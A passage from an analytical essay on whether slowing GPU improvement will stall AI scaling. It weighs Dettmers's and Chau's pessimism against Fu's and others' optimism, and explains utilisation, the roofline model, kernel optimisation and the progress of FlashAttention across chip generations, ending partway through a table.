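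The group also used agents to build a "megakernel", which combines many of a model's operations in one program. People had needed helper code to keep track of an earlier megakernel, but the agents built this one without it. This account comes from one expert team describing its own work. An agent that writes a matrix-multiplication kernel in an hour still cannot make the chip exceed its peak speed. Agents should help most with operations that nobody has tuned yet, which is where Chau expected trouble.

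Dettmers expects little from new designs for a different reason. He says unrelated ideas can multiply each other's effect, but ideas within one field mostly refine one another. He regards the transformer as close to physically optimal because it combines the simplest way of processing information locally with the simplest way of pooling it from a distance (attention). He thinks state-based models, a well-known alternative, address the same problem and add very little. He supports this view with general reasoning and a comparison with theoretical physics, but does not measure how far transformers are from any optimum.

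### Paying exponentially more for linear progress

If hardware stops improving, developers can still buy more of it, but Chau thought the cost would soon become a serious constraint. He cites SemiAnalysis's estimates that training a one-trillion-parameter model would cost about $300 million and take about three months on 100,000 A100s, while a ten-trillion-parameter model would cost about $30 billion and take over two years on a million A100s.

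The compute required rises a hundredfold because the number of training tokens is assumed to grow with the number of parameters, and FLOP depend on the product of the two. Ten times as many chips would therefore need ten times as long, or about 30 months. But the newer B200 is eight times as fast as an A100 in dense FP16, so a million B200s would finish in about four months at equal utilisation. Dettmers is in effect claiming that developers cannot count on another speedup of this kind.

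He puts it as a general law: linear progress needs exponential resources. The law is easiest to follow with a formula. Suppose a model's quality *Q* goes up by one point whenever the computation used to train it doubles. Computation is spending *S* times FLOP per dollar *h*, so

**Q = log₂(S × h) = log₂ S + log₂ h**

If *h* doubles every two years, quality rises by half a point a year on a constant budget. This is what Dettmers means when he says that exponentially improving GPUs used to cancel the exponential cost of scaling. If *h* stops growing, spending has to double every two years for quality to keep rising at the same rate. A $100 million training budget would grow to $3.2 billion after ten years and $102 billion after twenty.

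Dettmers gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" from December 2025. He offers no calculation for this estimate, and the formula alone does not imply such a short deadline. The estimate would make sense only if developers were increasing computation much faster than GPUs improved.

The computation used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 18 doublings. At the long-run rate of 41% a year, better performance per dollar would have supplied about three of them. Nearly all the rest must have come from larger budgets, with some help from better utilisation. GPU improvements therefore did not come close to offsetting the cost of scaling at the frontier, which is a problem for Dettmers's account of the past. Budgets cannot keep growing at that rate whatever happens to GPUs, and this is a better argument for an approaching slowdown than the one Dettmers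 gives. How soon the slowdown comes depends on how much money investors will provide. A reply to Chau suggested that nobody might ever spend more than $10 billion on one run, but also that large profits from AI could bring in far more investment.

### Which claims can be tested

The law about exponential resources is hard to test because it does not specify how much a given step costs or when the money runs out. It is also compatible with long periods of fast progress, such as the decades in which chip density kept doubling. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* described the cost of improvement as unsustainable in 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

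Both men also made more specific claims, and these can turn out to be wrong.

| Claim | Date | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar peaked (Dettmers) | About 2018 | Later chips with more speed per dollar in the same format, such as the GB200 |
| GPUs will not improve meaningfully again (Dettmers) | From December 2025 | A new generation with much more speed per dollar in the same format |
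| Rack-level gains run out (Dettmers) | 2026 or 2027 | Large gains from rack design after 2027 |
| Scaling reaches its physical limit (Dettmers) | End of 2026 or 2027 | Larger training runs after 2027 that still give clearly better models |
| Most sources of progress have stalled (Chau) | By 2033 | Several of them still improving at their old rates |
| AGI is less than 5% likely (Chau) | By 2043 | AGI before then |

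### From "no better GPUs" to "no AGI"

Dettmers's route from chips to AGI has several steps:

1. GPUs stop improving.
2. Each further improvement in AI then costs exponentially more.
3. Within a year or two, developers can no longer build what the next improvement requires.
4. Better architectures and software do not make up for the loss.
5. The systems that exist by then are not AGI.

If the first four steps are all correct, progress will plateau. Dettmers claims only in the fifth that the plateau lies below AGI, and his support for that claim has little to do with GPUs. He defines AGI as including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. He argues that robots learn according to scaling laws much like those of language models, but that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. He adds that factories already have specialised machines that a general-purpose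 robot could not match, and that many household chores are not worth automating. Someone who defines AGI by intellectual work alone can accept his claims about chips and robots and still ask how capable the last affordable model will be, a question Dettmers doesn't answer.

The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with another part of his essay. Dettmers warns the largest AI companies that their hardware could lose its value, because smaller developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach nearly the same performance with far fewer resources. He says these developers might build the best model if they "innovate beyond scale", which would take substantial progress in software. He could reply that such progress only provides existing abilities with fewer resources, since he holds that even a superintelligence would fill gaps in capability without extending the frontier. But a method that reaches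 today's performance with a tenth of the computation usually lets a developer with more hardware achieve better performance by using the full amount.

Chau's argument has a similar gap. He uses Open Philanthropy's definition of AGI, which requires AI to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. His essay covers hardware, and he left algorithms and data to two further parts. Without those, a slowdown in hardware is weak support for a probability below 5%, and he acknowledges that the date also depends on factors like the complexity of human thought. By January 2025, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Brian Chau* (2025), he was arguing that scaling itself had started to show diminishing returns.

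Both authors think AI would still matter if progress plateaued. Chau wrote that wide adoption of 2023's models, with no further improvement, would be an economic revolution, and Dettmers expects most of the value to come from applying existing AI across the economy.

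## The case that large gains remain

Within a week of Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu published a reply titled *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu worked on FlashAttention and now leads kernel research at Together AI, which rents out GPUs and runs models for customers. He accepts that hardware has real constraints. But he argues, according to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that today's systems are nowhere near their theoretical limits, and that designing software and hardware together will bring "the next order of magnitude in performance".

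Other optimists accept that each technique runs out, but argue that another always follows. Their argument depends less on idle capacity, and either argument could fail without the other. Engineers might find most of the idle capacity unusable and still get much better chips, or they might put most of it to use while chips improve little.

### The size of the idle capacity

Fu identifies three sources of further gains. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), and inference is often in the single digits. Four-bit training is still to come. Today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect the gains from clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs.

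Published figures are consistent with the 20%. Nesov, who writes about AI computing on internet forums, quotes Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Behemoth, which gives 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs in FP8. If these were H100s, which have an eight-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, utilisation was 20%. DeepSeek-V3 used far fewer chips, 2,048 H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. The H800 is an export version of the H100 with the same eight-bit speed but slower links between chips.

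The table below expresses Fu's reserves as rough multipliers. The assumptions are illustrative and are not Fu's: utilisation doubles to 40%, four-bit arithmetic doubles the speed without harming the model, and the next run uses 100,000 B200s. The last column uses the GB200 price and the H100's 2025 price.

| Change | Gain over DeepSeek-V3 | Gain over Behemoth | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
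| Utilisation from 20% to 40% | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| FP8 to FP4 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| H100-class chip to B200 | 2.5× | 2.5× | 1.8× |
| 100,000 GPUs | 49× | 3× | 1× |
| All together | about 490× | about 30× | about 7× |

Most of the 490× comes from spending more on a larger cluster. The sevenfold gain per dollar is a better measure of what Fu has found. GPU makers would need between five and six years to match it at the long-run rate of 41% a year.

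Developers can benefit from the cluster factor only while budgets grow. Nesov expects the cost of individual training systems to reach around $100 billion, after which they could grow little faster than chips improve, unless reliable agents arrive first. Larger clusters may also matter less than Fu assumes. Glenn Lockwood, who worked on the architecture of Microsoft's huge training clusters, spoke about their scale at a supercomputing meeting in 2025. A year later, by then at another company, he returned with the updated view that *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026).

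The claim that models lag behind hardware is easier to accept. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a forum thread, gives one reason. When a new generation of chips arrives, there are too few to serve a flagship model to every user, so it makes sense to use the first ones to train a model that will run on the rest once they exist. But a lag only delays gains that chip makers have already achieved. If GPUs stopped improving tomorrow, models would catch up within a generation or so, and there would be no more gains from this source.

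### Why the chips are idle

Better code can't eliminate all low utilisation, because some of it comes from how people measure it. Measured against the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, Behemoth's 390 trillion would be 39%. A run can look half as efficient just because its developer chose a format with twice the peak. DeepSeek describes its FP8 training as mixed-precision, meaning that some steps keep more bits and so gain nothing from the higher peak.

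The first two rows of the table therefore overlap. Suppose a developer moves from FP8 to FP4, which doubles peak throughput, and the run becomes 1.5 times as fast. Utilisation would fall from 20% to 15%, so there would appear to be more headroom than before, although part of that headroom is just the shortfall from the twofold speedup that FP4 allows in theory.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* also attributes part of the problem to hardware limits on memory capacity, computational efficiency and the bandwidth of the links between chips. DeepSeek worked around these limits partly by changing the model, for example by adopting a form of attention that needs less memory. Gains of this kind take research as well as better code.

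Single-digit utilisation is roughly what we should expect for inference, given the memory limit. An H100 serving a single user would reach only about 0.3% utilisation even with perfect code. The balance point is about 300 tokens, so a batch of 30 cannot exceed 10%.

Many recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, make this harder because they use a *mixture-of-experts* design, which splits much of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. If each token uses one-sixteenth of the experts, the batch has to contain about 4,800 tokens before each expert receives 300. The chip also has to read a separate key-value cache for each user, so adding users slows everyone's answers. A company that sells fast answers may therefore choose to leave arithmetic units idle. Reiner Pope, a former Google chip architect who now runs the chip start-up MatX, begins his blackboard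 lecture in Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope* with this relation between batch size, cost and speed.

Dettmers himself accepts that some gains remain. He notes that serving a large model efficiently takes many GPUs and enough users to keep them busy, and he thinks better software could remove this requirement. Small operators could then run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. That would help many people, but it would not make the leaders more efficient.

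Latency, the fixed delay before each step, can keep a chip from reaching even the speed its memory bandwidth allows. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate that a B200's memory bandwidth would allow up to 3,047 tokens per second for one user in the case they examine, but report that real GPUs fall far short of this, and attribute the gap to latency. Part of the delay comes from starting and stopping many separate kernels, which programmers can fix by merging the kernels. The rest is harder to remove. According to SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while memory latency has not improved at all.

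The 3,047 figure also assumes no speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This produces more than one token each time the weights are read, so a better method can raise the ceiling.

### What Dettmers and Fu agree on

The two spoke in January 2026 on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. On hardware, both kept to the arguments of their essays. Dettmers talked about memory movement and the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by storing data in one place and processing it in another. Fu responded by pointing to utilisation and the lag between hardware and models. They did agree that AI's effects depend on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

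They also agree that agents are useful. Dettmers advised people to use them or be left behind, though he spent more than 100 hours building an agent system for his email and then found that he was faster with plain Gmail. Fu said that agents had crossed a threshold even for writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss". If Fu is right, putting the idle capacity to use will take much less work than it used to.

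His company, Together AI, has since published a test of this. In *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, agents rewrote and merged the kernels of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. On a B200, the model then produced 2,118 tokens per second, 28% more than the 1,649 it produced with the company's hand-written megakernel. Without speculative decoding, the GPU must read all of the model's roughly 1.2 billion parameters to produce each token. At two bytes per parameter, a B200, which reads about 8 trillion bytes per second, could produce at most about 3,300 tokens per second. Further kernel work could therefore make the agents' version at most about 1.6 times as fast.

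Together AI sells this kind of work, and it chose both the model and the comparison. The new chip alone could explain another speedup it reports. Together AI says that within a week of getting Blackwell chips, its team had kernels running on them up to twice as fast as NVIDIA's own library runs on H100s, but the company also says that Blackwell's tensor cores are 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the previous generation's. The claim does show that a good team can adapt to new hardware very quickly.

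### Replacing one technique with another

The second argument is that Dettmers's list of one-off features describes normal progress, in which each gain is followed by another. This argument doesn't depend on there being idle capacity. Dally's accounts of NVIDIA's gains fit this pattern, and the Blackwell generation added features missing from Dettmers's list, such as 256 kilobytes of very fast memory for the tensor cores.

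NVIDIA's chief technology officer, Michael Kagan, looks beyond the individual chip for the next gains. In Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan*, he credits NVIDIA's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, the networking company he co-founded, with helping to turn NVIDIA from a chip company into a designer of whole AI systems. He also discusses clusters of a million GPUs as a way to scale beyond Moore's law. NVIDIA's fastest links joined eight GPUs in most H100 systems and join 72 in Blackwell's NVL72. These links let many chips share one model's weights and caches, which can make each chip more productive. Beyond the point where this helps, enlarging a cluster mostly adds computation at the same price per unit.

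Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, puts more weight on co-design, which means fitting the model, the kernels and the chip to one another. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that repeated 2× gains multiply to 100×, and that these gains exceed those from faster chips. One of his examples is DeepSeek, which shaped the experts in its model to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips (the H100's generation). The model runs poorly on Google's TPUs for the same reason, so co-design for one chip can reduce performance on another.

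A hundredfold gain takes almost seven independent doublings. Dettmers denies that such gains are independent, since he holds that ideas in one field mostly refine each other. Seven gains of 2× multiply to 128×, but if overlap reduces each one to 1.5×, they multiply to only 17×.

Specialised inference chips and new architectures are further candidates, and the podcast with Dettmers and Fu covered both. Most of these speakers have a commercial interest: Kagan's employer sells the clusters, Pope's company, MatX, is developing new chips to sell, Dwarkesh Patel discloses that he has invested in MatX, and Dylan Patel's firm sells research on the industry. Dally also works for NVIDIA, but he has spoken openly of diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling.

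### How far to trust the record

A forecast from 2019, when people were already calling Moore's law a dying trend, gives a rough test of the replacement argument. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported on a talk that year in which Dally said he expected inference to move towards four-bit numbers. He also said that researchers could prune 90% of the neurons from some layers without losing accuracy, and NVIDIA had built an experimental module with 36 dies. The Next Platform itself predicted that NVIDIA would put a separate deep-learning accelerator into its data-centre GPUs, perhaps in the next generation.

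Two of these ideas became important, four-bit floating-point arithmetic and putting two dies in one package, and Blackwell uses both. Pruning has helped much less, because many models don't use the one pattern of zeros that NVIDIA's hardware supports. NVIDIA improved its tensor cores in the next generation instead of adding the separate accelerator. So the replacements did come, and insiders could name some of them years ahead, but Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the two that worked as short-term solutions.

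The record is also short. From the K20X to the B200, the top chips made five jumps in dense speed at 16 bits or more, of roughly 5.4×, 5.9×, 2.5×, 3.2× and 2.5×. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next *n* attempts will all succeed after *s* successes in a row, for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate:

**P = (s + 1) / (s + n + 1)**

By Laplace's rule of succession, five successes give a 6/7 (86%) chance of one more and a 6/11 (55%) chance of five more. The rule ignores everything engineers know about chips, so these numbers only show how little five cases can prove. The latest case is also weaker than it looks, because each of the B200's dies is only about 26% faster than an H100 in dense FP16.

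Part of the past growth in AI computing capacity came from redirecting existing GPU production. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and could switch capacity to AI. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and expects some of the causes of this growth to fade. A thousandfold rise in a little over four years is nearly fivefold a year, well above the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reports for the latest year, so either the estimate is too high or growth has already slowed.

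Some optimists infer future gains directly from past ones. Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that if a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, the old version was about 90% waste, and the one before it 99%. This is a fair description of the old versions, but predicting future gains requires an estimate of how much waste is left in the current one, which the argument doesn't provide.

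### The questions in dispute

Dettmers and the optimists could settle much of their disagreement by answering four questions.

1. How much utilisation can engineers reach? Fu needs a large part of the gap to be poor software. If memory and the links between chips cause most of it, programmers can recover only the remainder. The answer will differ between training and inference, and between a company with millions of users and one with a hundred.

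2. How few bits will work? In 2019 Dally doubted that inference would go much below four bits, because accuracy starts to suffer. Developers have now begun to use that last step. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* describes a 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that comes with its experts in FP4 and its attention in FP8. Storing weights in four bits is easier than training with four-bit arithmetic, so Fu's training gain may still be ahead.

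3. What will the next generation of chips cost? A faster chip helps less if its price rises too. Dylan Patel predicts in Dwarkesh Patel's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, will be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. He also expects a severe memory shortage. Either could keep prices high even while the technology improves.

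4. What will new ideas cost? Dettmers has some evidence against his own pessimism. In 2024 an open model with eight billion parameters solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. He noticed that it often got function names slightly wrong, and matching them to the nearest real name raised its score to 7%. Making sure that it closed its commands properly raised this to 14%, and further changes to 24%, about level with GPT-4o's 25%. These were cheap ideas with a large effect, but they helped a weak model catch up with a stronger one. Dettmers doubts that ideas this cheap can still improve the best models.

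## Kernel optimisation: how close software comes to the hardware's limit

The utilisation a kernel can reach depends on what it computes. Tuned code for a large matrix multiplication already reaches most of a chip's peak speed, but no code could reach even 1% of that speed for a language model answering a single user.

### The roofline model

A kernel can run no faster than the chip's arithmetic units, and no faster than memory can supply them with numbers. The roofline model combines the two limits:

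**attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

On a graph with arithmetic intensity on the horizontal axis, this gives a line that rises and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof.

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) lists the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's B200 as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, while NVIDIA quotes 2,500 trillion for the fastest version. The B200's memory supplies about 8 trillion bytes per second, so the slope meets the flat top at about 280 FLOP per byte.

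In training, for example, a chip may multiply a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, stored at two bytes per number, by another large matrix. When a model generates one token for one user, the chip multiplies that same matrix by a single vector.

| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.1 trillion | 134 million |
| Bytes moved | 403 million | 134 million |
| FLOP per byte | 2,730 | 1 |
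| Attainable FLOP/s | 2,250 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Share of peak | 100% | 0.4% |

The matrix product takes at least 0.49 milliseconds of arithmetic but only 0.05 milliseconds of memory traffic, so good code can do all the memory transfers while the arithmetic runs. The vector product is limited by memory traffic, even with better code.

### What a kernel engineer does

The 2,730 FLOP per byte in the table assumes that the chip reads every number only once, but simple code reads the same numbers repeatedly. In the obvious kernel, each thread computes one entry of the result by reading a whole row of the first matrix and a whole column of the second. For every multiply-add (two FLOP) it reads two numbers (four bytes), so the kernel's arithmetic intensity is only 0.5 FLOP per byte. Without help from its caches, the chip would read each number 8,192 times and run at less than 0.2% of peak.

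*Tiling* removes most of these repeated reads. Each of the B200's 148 processor blocks has its own small, fast *shared memory*. The kernel copies a square piece of each matrix into this memory and uses every number there many times before fetching the next pieces. If a processor block calculates a *T* by *T* tile of the result, its arithmetic intensity is *T*/2 FLOP per byte. A 128 by 128 tile therefore gives 64 FLOP per byte, 128 times as many as the simple kernel. Neighbouring processor blocks need the same pieces, and a larger cache that they share can supply them, which closes much of the remaining gap to 280 FLOP per byte.

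*Overlapping* means fetching the next tiles while the arithmetic units work on the current ones. If fetching and multiplying each take a microsecond, overlapping them cuts the time per tile from two microseconds to one. On Blackwell chips, a copy engine moves tiles from main memory to shared memory, and the tensor cores multiply them and write the results to a separate *tensor memory* (*MpFA*, 2026). Earlier chips kept the results in registers, the tiny stores that threads also need for everything else.

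*Fusing* means doing several operations in one kernel, so that intermediate results never go to main memory. This can save a lot of time in attention, which calculates a score for each token against every other token, converts the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. A model runs many copies of this process in parallel, called heads. With 8,192 tokens, one head has 67 million scores. If separate kernels do the three steps, the chip writes the scores, reads them, writes the weights and reads those. This moves 537 million bytes to and from main memory, which takes 67 microseconds on a B200. The arithmetic takes only 15 microseconds in a typical head, which has 128 numbers per token. A fused kernel has to move only the inputs and the final output, about 8 million bytes, which takes about one microsecond.

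Fusing attention is harder than it sounds because of the middle step, called softmax. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that each token's weights add up to one. To keep the numbers from overflowing, programs first subtract the token's largest score, which they seem to need the whole row of scores to find. The solution is to correct earlier work as the kernel goes along. It keeps the largest score so far, *m*, and the sum so far, *ℓ*, and updates both after each tile:

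**m_new = max(m_old, largest score in the tile)**

**ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + sum of e^(score − m_new) over the tile**

Suppose the first tile has scores 1 and 3, and the second has a score of 5. After the first tile, *m* is 3 and *ℓ* is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. After the second, *m* is 5 and *ℓ* is 1.135 × e⁻² + 1 = 1.154, the same as the full sum e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + 1. The kernel corrects the running average of values in the same way. The memory it needs therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of that length, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains.

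### How large first-time gains can be

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that better software, algorithms and chip architecture are the most promising places to look for speed now that transistors cannot get much smaller. They also expected these gains to come unevenly and to diminish. Their standard example multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on an ordinary multi-core processor. One of the co-authors, Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, lists the timings that he and his colleagues use in teaching at MIT:

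| Version | Time (s) | Speed-up over Python | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1× | about 0% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 118× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 385× | 0.3% |
| All cores in use | 3.04 | 6,921× | 5.4% |
| Tiling by repeated division | 1.30 | 16,197× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272× | 23.5% |
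| Vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 53,292× | 41.7% |

Changing the order of the loops makes the program 6.5 times as fast with almost no new code. A processor reads memory in blocks of neighbouring numbers, according to lecture slides from UC Riverside. In the original order, the program reads down a column of the second matrix, where successive entries are 4,096 numbers apart, so it fetches a whole block to use one number.

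The first five changes give a combined speedup of 6,921×, and the last three, which take more skill, give 7.7×. The code then runs at 42% of peak, so at most another 2.4× remains. This fits Chau's view that engineers can make a large gain once. But a 53,000× speedup was never available to machine learning, because people who train networks use libraries that have long included most of these changes. Large first-time gains remained only for operations that had no good library kernel, which included attention until 2022.

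### FlashAttention from version 1 to version 4

FlashAttention is the best available record of repeated work on one operation. The first version relied mainly on tiling and fusing. *FlashAttention* (2022) pointed out that earlier attempts to speed up attention did not always save time, because they focused on reducing FLOP and tended to ignore memory traffic. The new kernel calculated exact attention and was two to four times as fast as the standard code, according to *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023).

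The 2022 paper also proved that no exact method can improve on its memory traffic by more than a constant factor for every size of on-chip memory. The first version therefore achieved most of the possible gains from moving less data to and from main memory, and later gains had to come from elsewhere. There was still plenty of room for improvement, since version 1 ran at no more than 124 trillion FLOP/s on an A100, 40% of the peak.

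Version 2 reached 230 trillion FLOP/s on the same chip. Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that this took a complete rewrite. Version 1 lost some of its time correcting the running sums. An A100 can do 312 trillion FLOP/s in matrix multiplications but only 19.5 trillion in other arithmetic, so each operation of the other kind takes 16 times as long, according to Together AI. Version 2 does fewer of these slower operations. Version 1 also gave each head to one group of threads, so a single long text and a model with 32 heads would occupy only 32 of the A100's 108 processor blocks. Version 2 splits the text as well, so it can use the other blocks too.

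On the newer H100, version 2 of FlashAttention reached only 35% to 40% of peak. It did not use the chip's new instructions, and slides from Colfax Research (2024) show that the older matrix instruction could reach at most two-thirds of the H100's peak speed. Version 3 used the new instructions and overlapped softmax with the matrix multiplications. The blog post *FlashAttention-3* reports that it reached 740 trillion FLOP/s, or 75% of peak, and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2. The conference paper by Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues reports a higher best figure of 840 trillion FLOP/s, or 85% of peak.

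Version 3 does not run on the B200, because Blackwell chips do not support the H100's matrix instructions. Blackwell also has a different bottleneck. Zadouri and colleagues count the clock cycles that one processor block needs for a tile of 128 by 128 scores. The B200's tensor cores take 1,024 cycles for the two matrix multiplications, half as many as the H100's. But the circuit that calculates exponentials is no faster than the H100's and also takes 1,024 cycles. If the chip did the two jobs one after the other, its tensor cores would be idle half the time even with no other delay.

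Version 4 therefore works on two tiles at once, so that the tensor cores multiply for one while other circuits do the softmax for the other. It also reduces the softmax work in two ways:

- For 10% to 25% of the scores, it calculates the exponential on the ordinary multiply-add units. It splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which only requires changing the number's exponent bits, and a fractional power, which a cubic polynomial approximates. The polynomial's largest error is about 0.009%, far below the 0.39% that rounding to 16 bits can introduce anyway.
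- It corrects the running sums only when the largest score has risen by enough to change the scale by more than a factor of 256. A final division removes any difference, so smaller corrections can wait.

Version 4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of peak. It is 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library in the forward pass.

| Version | Chip | Best 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Speed-up |
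|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 124 | 40% | 2–4× over standard attention |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% | about 2× over version 1 |
| 2 | H100 | – | 35–40% | – |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 740, later 840 | 75%, later 85% | 1.5–2× over version 2 |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% | 1.1–1.3× over cuDNN 9.13 |

From version 1 to version 4, the best speed rose 13-fold, because the chips' peak rose 7.2-fold and utilisation rose 1.8-fold. Nearly all of the utilisation gain came from version 2. Since then, kernel engineers have mostly been regaining, on each new chip, the utilisation they had on the previous one.

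Without the later work, the gains from new chips would be much smaller. A buyer who moved from the A100 to the H100 and kept version 2 got only about half of the new chip's advantage in attention. But the work no longer adds much beyond those gains.

### What is left on the current chip

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) show in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* how little speed is left to gain once experts have tuned a kernel for a chip. Their September 2026 kernel builds on the design of FlashAttention version 4 and is on average 7.3% faster than version 4 on a B200.

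The gain is smaller for language models. Most of these use *causal* attention, which computes each token's output from only that token and the ones before it. With causal attention, the new kernel is 1.5% slower in the forward pass and 8% faster in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass involves 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so if both passes run at similar speeds, attention runs about 5% faster overall during training.

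Stashuk and colleagues also profiled the forward pass without the causal restriction. The tensor cores were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the remaining idle time would raise the speed by only 3.7%. This is compatible with version 4 reaching 71% of peak, because the profile measures the share of cycles used, while the peak on the data sheet assumes a particular clock speed. A hot chip under full load may run below that clock speed, which would lower the maximum speed of any kernel.

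Some of the latest gains also come from slightly different arithmetic. In non-causal attention, the new kernel subtracts a fixed number from all the scores instead of tracking the largest score. This number cancels out in exact arithmetic, but in practice scores that are too large would exceed the range of the number format and give wrong results. The kernel also uses a cruder approximation for every exponential. These changes reduce precision inside the kernel, so they are limited by how much error a model can tolerate.

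Chip designers can also remove a bottleneck, which can make software workarounds for it obsolete. The B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so replacing them with other instructions gains much less on the newer chip. Lower precision makes this bottleneck worse, because eight-bit numbers double the speed of the tensor cores but not of the exponentials. The H100 version of FlashAttention reaches only about 66% of peak in FP8, against 85% in 16 bits. On a B200, the exponential circuit alone would limit eight-bit attention to half of the peak. Engineers will therefore keep finding optimisations to make, but much of their work will consist of reaching speeds already listed on the chip's data sheet.

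### The effort of regaining ground

The H100 came out in 2022 and FlashAttention-3 in 2024. NVIDIA introduced the B200 in 2024, and *FlashAttention-4*, a blog post accompanying the paper, reports that the team first released its code eight months before the post. Software lags behind hardware partly because many separate things need tuning. Causal attention, for example, gives some processor blocks much more work than others. Starting the longest pieces of work first gained 4% to 14% on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but keeping the right data in the cache took further rearrangement.

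Code tuned for one chip often doesn't suit even a closely related one. According to *MpFA*, attention kernels for Blackwell gaming cards cannot make full use of Blackwell data-centre chips, which move data differently. FlashAttention's advantage depends on the size of a chip's fast memory and the number formats the chip supports, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026).

The same thing happens on ordinary processors. Schardl ran his matrix multiplication again on a newer machine with 48 cores. The version that used the compiler's vector instructions reached 3.4% of peak, down from 23% on the old machine. Writing those instructions by hand and reorganising the data raised this to 58%. Another change halved the reads from the fastest cache but made the program slower, because the instructions it relied on all had to use the same circuit. Schardl thinks this version might be faster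 on the next generation of processors, which have a second circuit for some of those instructions. An engineer often can't tell which version will be faster without writing and timing both.

Better tools are one of two things that keep the effort manageable. Zadouri and colleagues wrote version 4 in a Python-based language that compiles the forward kernel in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for version 3, so engineers can try ideas much faster. The team says that people with only a few months of GPU programming experience can now contribute useful extensions.

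The other is that everyone can use the result. The *FlashAttention-4* team worked with NVIDIA to put its techniques into cuDNN, and the newest cuDNN is now about as fast as version 4. A small gain is also worth more when more chips run the code. At about $37,000 per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 B200s costs $3.7 billion for the GPUs alone. A 1% speed-up across all its work is worth about $37 million of hardware, enough to pay a large team of engineers. So as clusters grow, companies can keep paying for kernel work long after the gain from each step has become small.

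### From single kernels to whole systems

Single kernels usually get closer to the hardware's peak than large training runs do. Dao reports that tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80% to 90% of peak on the A100, and attention up to 73%. Training GPT-style models with FlashAttention-2 ran at up to 225 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 72% of peak. But Together AI puts leading runs at about 20%, and Llama 4 Behemoth reached only 39% even when measured against the H100's 16-bit peak.

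Poor kernels are unlikely to explain most of the difference between 72% and 39%, because well-tuned kernels exist for the H100 as well. Large runs also lose time while chips wait for results from other chips. If a chip lacks the memory to keep intermediate results, it has to calculate them again, and MFU does not count the repeated work. FlashAttention repeats work on purpose, because recalculating the scores is faster than storing them. One of the five matrix multiplications in its backward pass is a repeat, so a backward pass that reaches 70% of peak when kernel engineers count all five reaches only 56% when the repeat is excluded, as in MFU. When a machine fails, the run has to go back to its last saved state. Throughput measured while everything was working leaves out this loss.

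These losses limit what better code can do. Suppose, for example, that a training step takes 100 milliseconds. The chips calculate at 70% of peak for 75 milliseconds and wait for data from other chips for the remaining 25.

| Improvement | Time per step (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1× |
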